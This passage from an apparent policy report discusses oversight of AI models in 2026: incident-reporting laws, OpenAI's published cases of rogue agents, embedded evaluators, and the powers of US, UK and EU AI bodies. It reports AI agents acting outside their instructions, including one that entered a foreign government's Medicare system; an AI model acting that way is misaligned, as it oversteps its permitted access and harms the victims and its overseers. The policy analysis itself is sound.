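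The American reporting laws would probably not have closed this gap. California's law mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. New York's, which was not yet in force, requires a company to inform New York, not the foreign government whose system an agent has entered. A rule for cases like the Medicare breach would have to cover attempts that did little damage and require the company to tell the victim. It would also have to specify how closely companies must watch their agents, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to look very hard for one.

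By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The record is useful, and a company that wanted only to protect its reputation might have published less, but the public can't know how many cases are missing. Evaluators inside the company might help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators should report incidents as well as assess models, and METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it publish its own view of them. If an evaluator could search the logs, a foreign government would be less likely to have to wait for a company to disclose an incident voluntarily.

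### What public AI bodies can do

The US testing office, CAISI, shows how quickly a public body can lose its ability to inform the public. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI's assessments had supposedly justified the Anthropic withdrawal, and the pause left the office unable to publish what it had found.

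The order also gives the director of the NSA the central decision of which models the government should review. The head of CAISI's parent agency is only one of several officials whom the departments in charge must consult. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, so choosing it makes sense as a way to get expertise. But the choice moves the work from an office that used to publish its results to one that classifies them. Congress may also pay more attention to enforcement than to testing. Kessler's bureau was asking Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, while the executive order provided no new money for evaluating models.

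The UK AI Security Institute is better funded than most such bodies. In 2025 its website listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release. Even so, it gets to test leading American models early, and Anthropic named it among the organisations that had tried to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

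British access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. The June letter covered all foreign nationals, which on its face included the institute's testers. It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the new framework. The UK did not respond when Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed it as still open in October. A British law giving the institute a right to inspect models would strengthen its position with the companies but wouldn't settle a conflict with American export controls.

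The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting largely through this office, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, the Commission has a published law that sets out companies' duties and lets them challenge its decisions in court.

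In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Because they also had other work, such as promoting European AI, far fewer were available to examine the most advanced models. The office can't make much use of its power to evaluate models without people who can design the tests and interpret the results, and AI companies can usually offer those people much higher salaries. The office is also part of the Commission, so it isn't independent in the way many survey respondents seem to want.

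| | Can order a company to withdraw a model | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Yes in practice, through export controls | Through CAISI's voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | Legal right |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Agreements with companies |

### What public trust adds

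Polls show little sign that these events changed what Americans want. The share who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed between early 2026 and that summer. If the Anthropic withdrawal had struck many people as heavy-handed, the share should have fallen. But many people probably hadn't followed it, since more than half of Verasight's respondents didn't feel familiar enough with the dispute to take a side a week after the withdrawal. Navigator found that support for more regulation rose over ten months, which is too long to connect the rise with any single event. Pew last asked about confidence in the government to regulate AI four months before the withdrawal, and nobody seems to have repeated the question since.

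Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order because it faced penalties under export law, not because the public trusted the department. It believed the order was a misunderstanding, and its compliance doesn't show that it saw the decision as legitimate. The company endorsed a power to block unsafe models but said that this action did not meet the standard of a fair process. Published rules would probably do more than better poll numbers to make AI companies see the government as legitimate.

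Low trust may have helped bring evaluators into the companies. From late August, news of agents acting outside their instructions appeared every week or two and increased demand for independent checks. A company the public fully trusted would have had less reason to let METR publish criticism of it. The need to win trust could also produce something that only looks like oversight, which is what Gyges suspects. Outsiders can best tell the difference by looking at the terms on publication and redaction.

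Low trust would do more harm in a longer or more disruptive dispute. Anthropic's customers lost two models for less than three weeks and could use others in the meantime. If the government blocked a model that hospitals depended on, and kept it off the market for a year based on classified evidence, it would be asking for a lot of trust from people who mostly don't trust it. Republicans and Democrats might support or oppose the decision according to who was president. Publishing a summary of the evidence, or letting an outside evaluator confirm it, would give people a reason to accept the decision even if they disliked the government.

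Secrecy also prevents people from forming a better opinion of a regulator that deserves one. In the game models, regulators do their job when enough users judge them by their record, but Americans can't currently see much of that record. CAISI may have found a serious danger in Fable 5 that Anthropic had missed, in which case the withdrawal was a success and the public should think more highly of the government. Or CAISI may have overreacted to a trivial flaw. People will assume whichever version fits how much they already trust the government.

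Openness won't necessarily increase trust, and sometimes it shouldn't. METR's review gave readers good reasons to worry more about Anthropic's monitoring, and OpenAI's list of incidents is unlikely to have reassured anyone.
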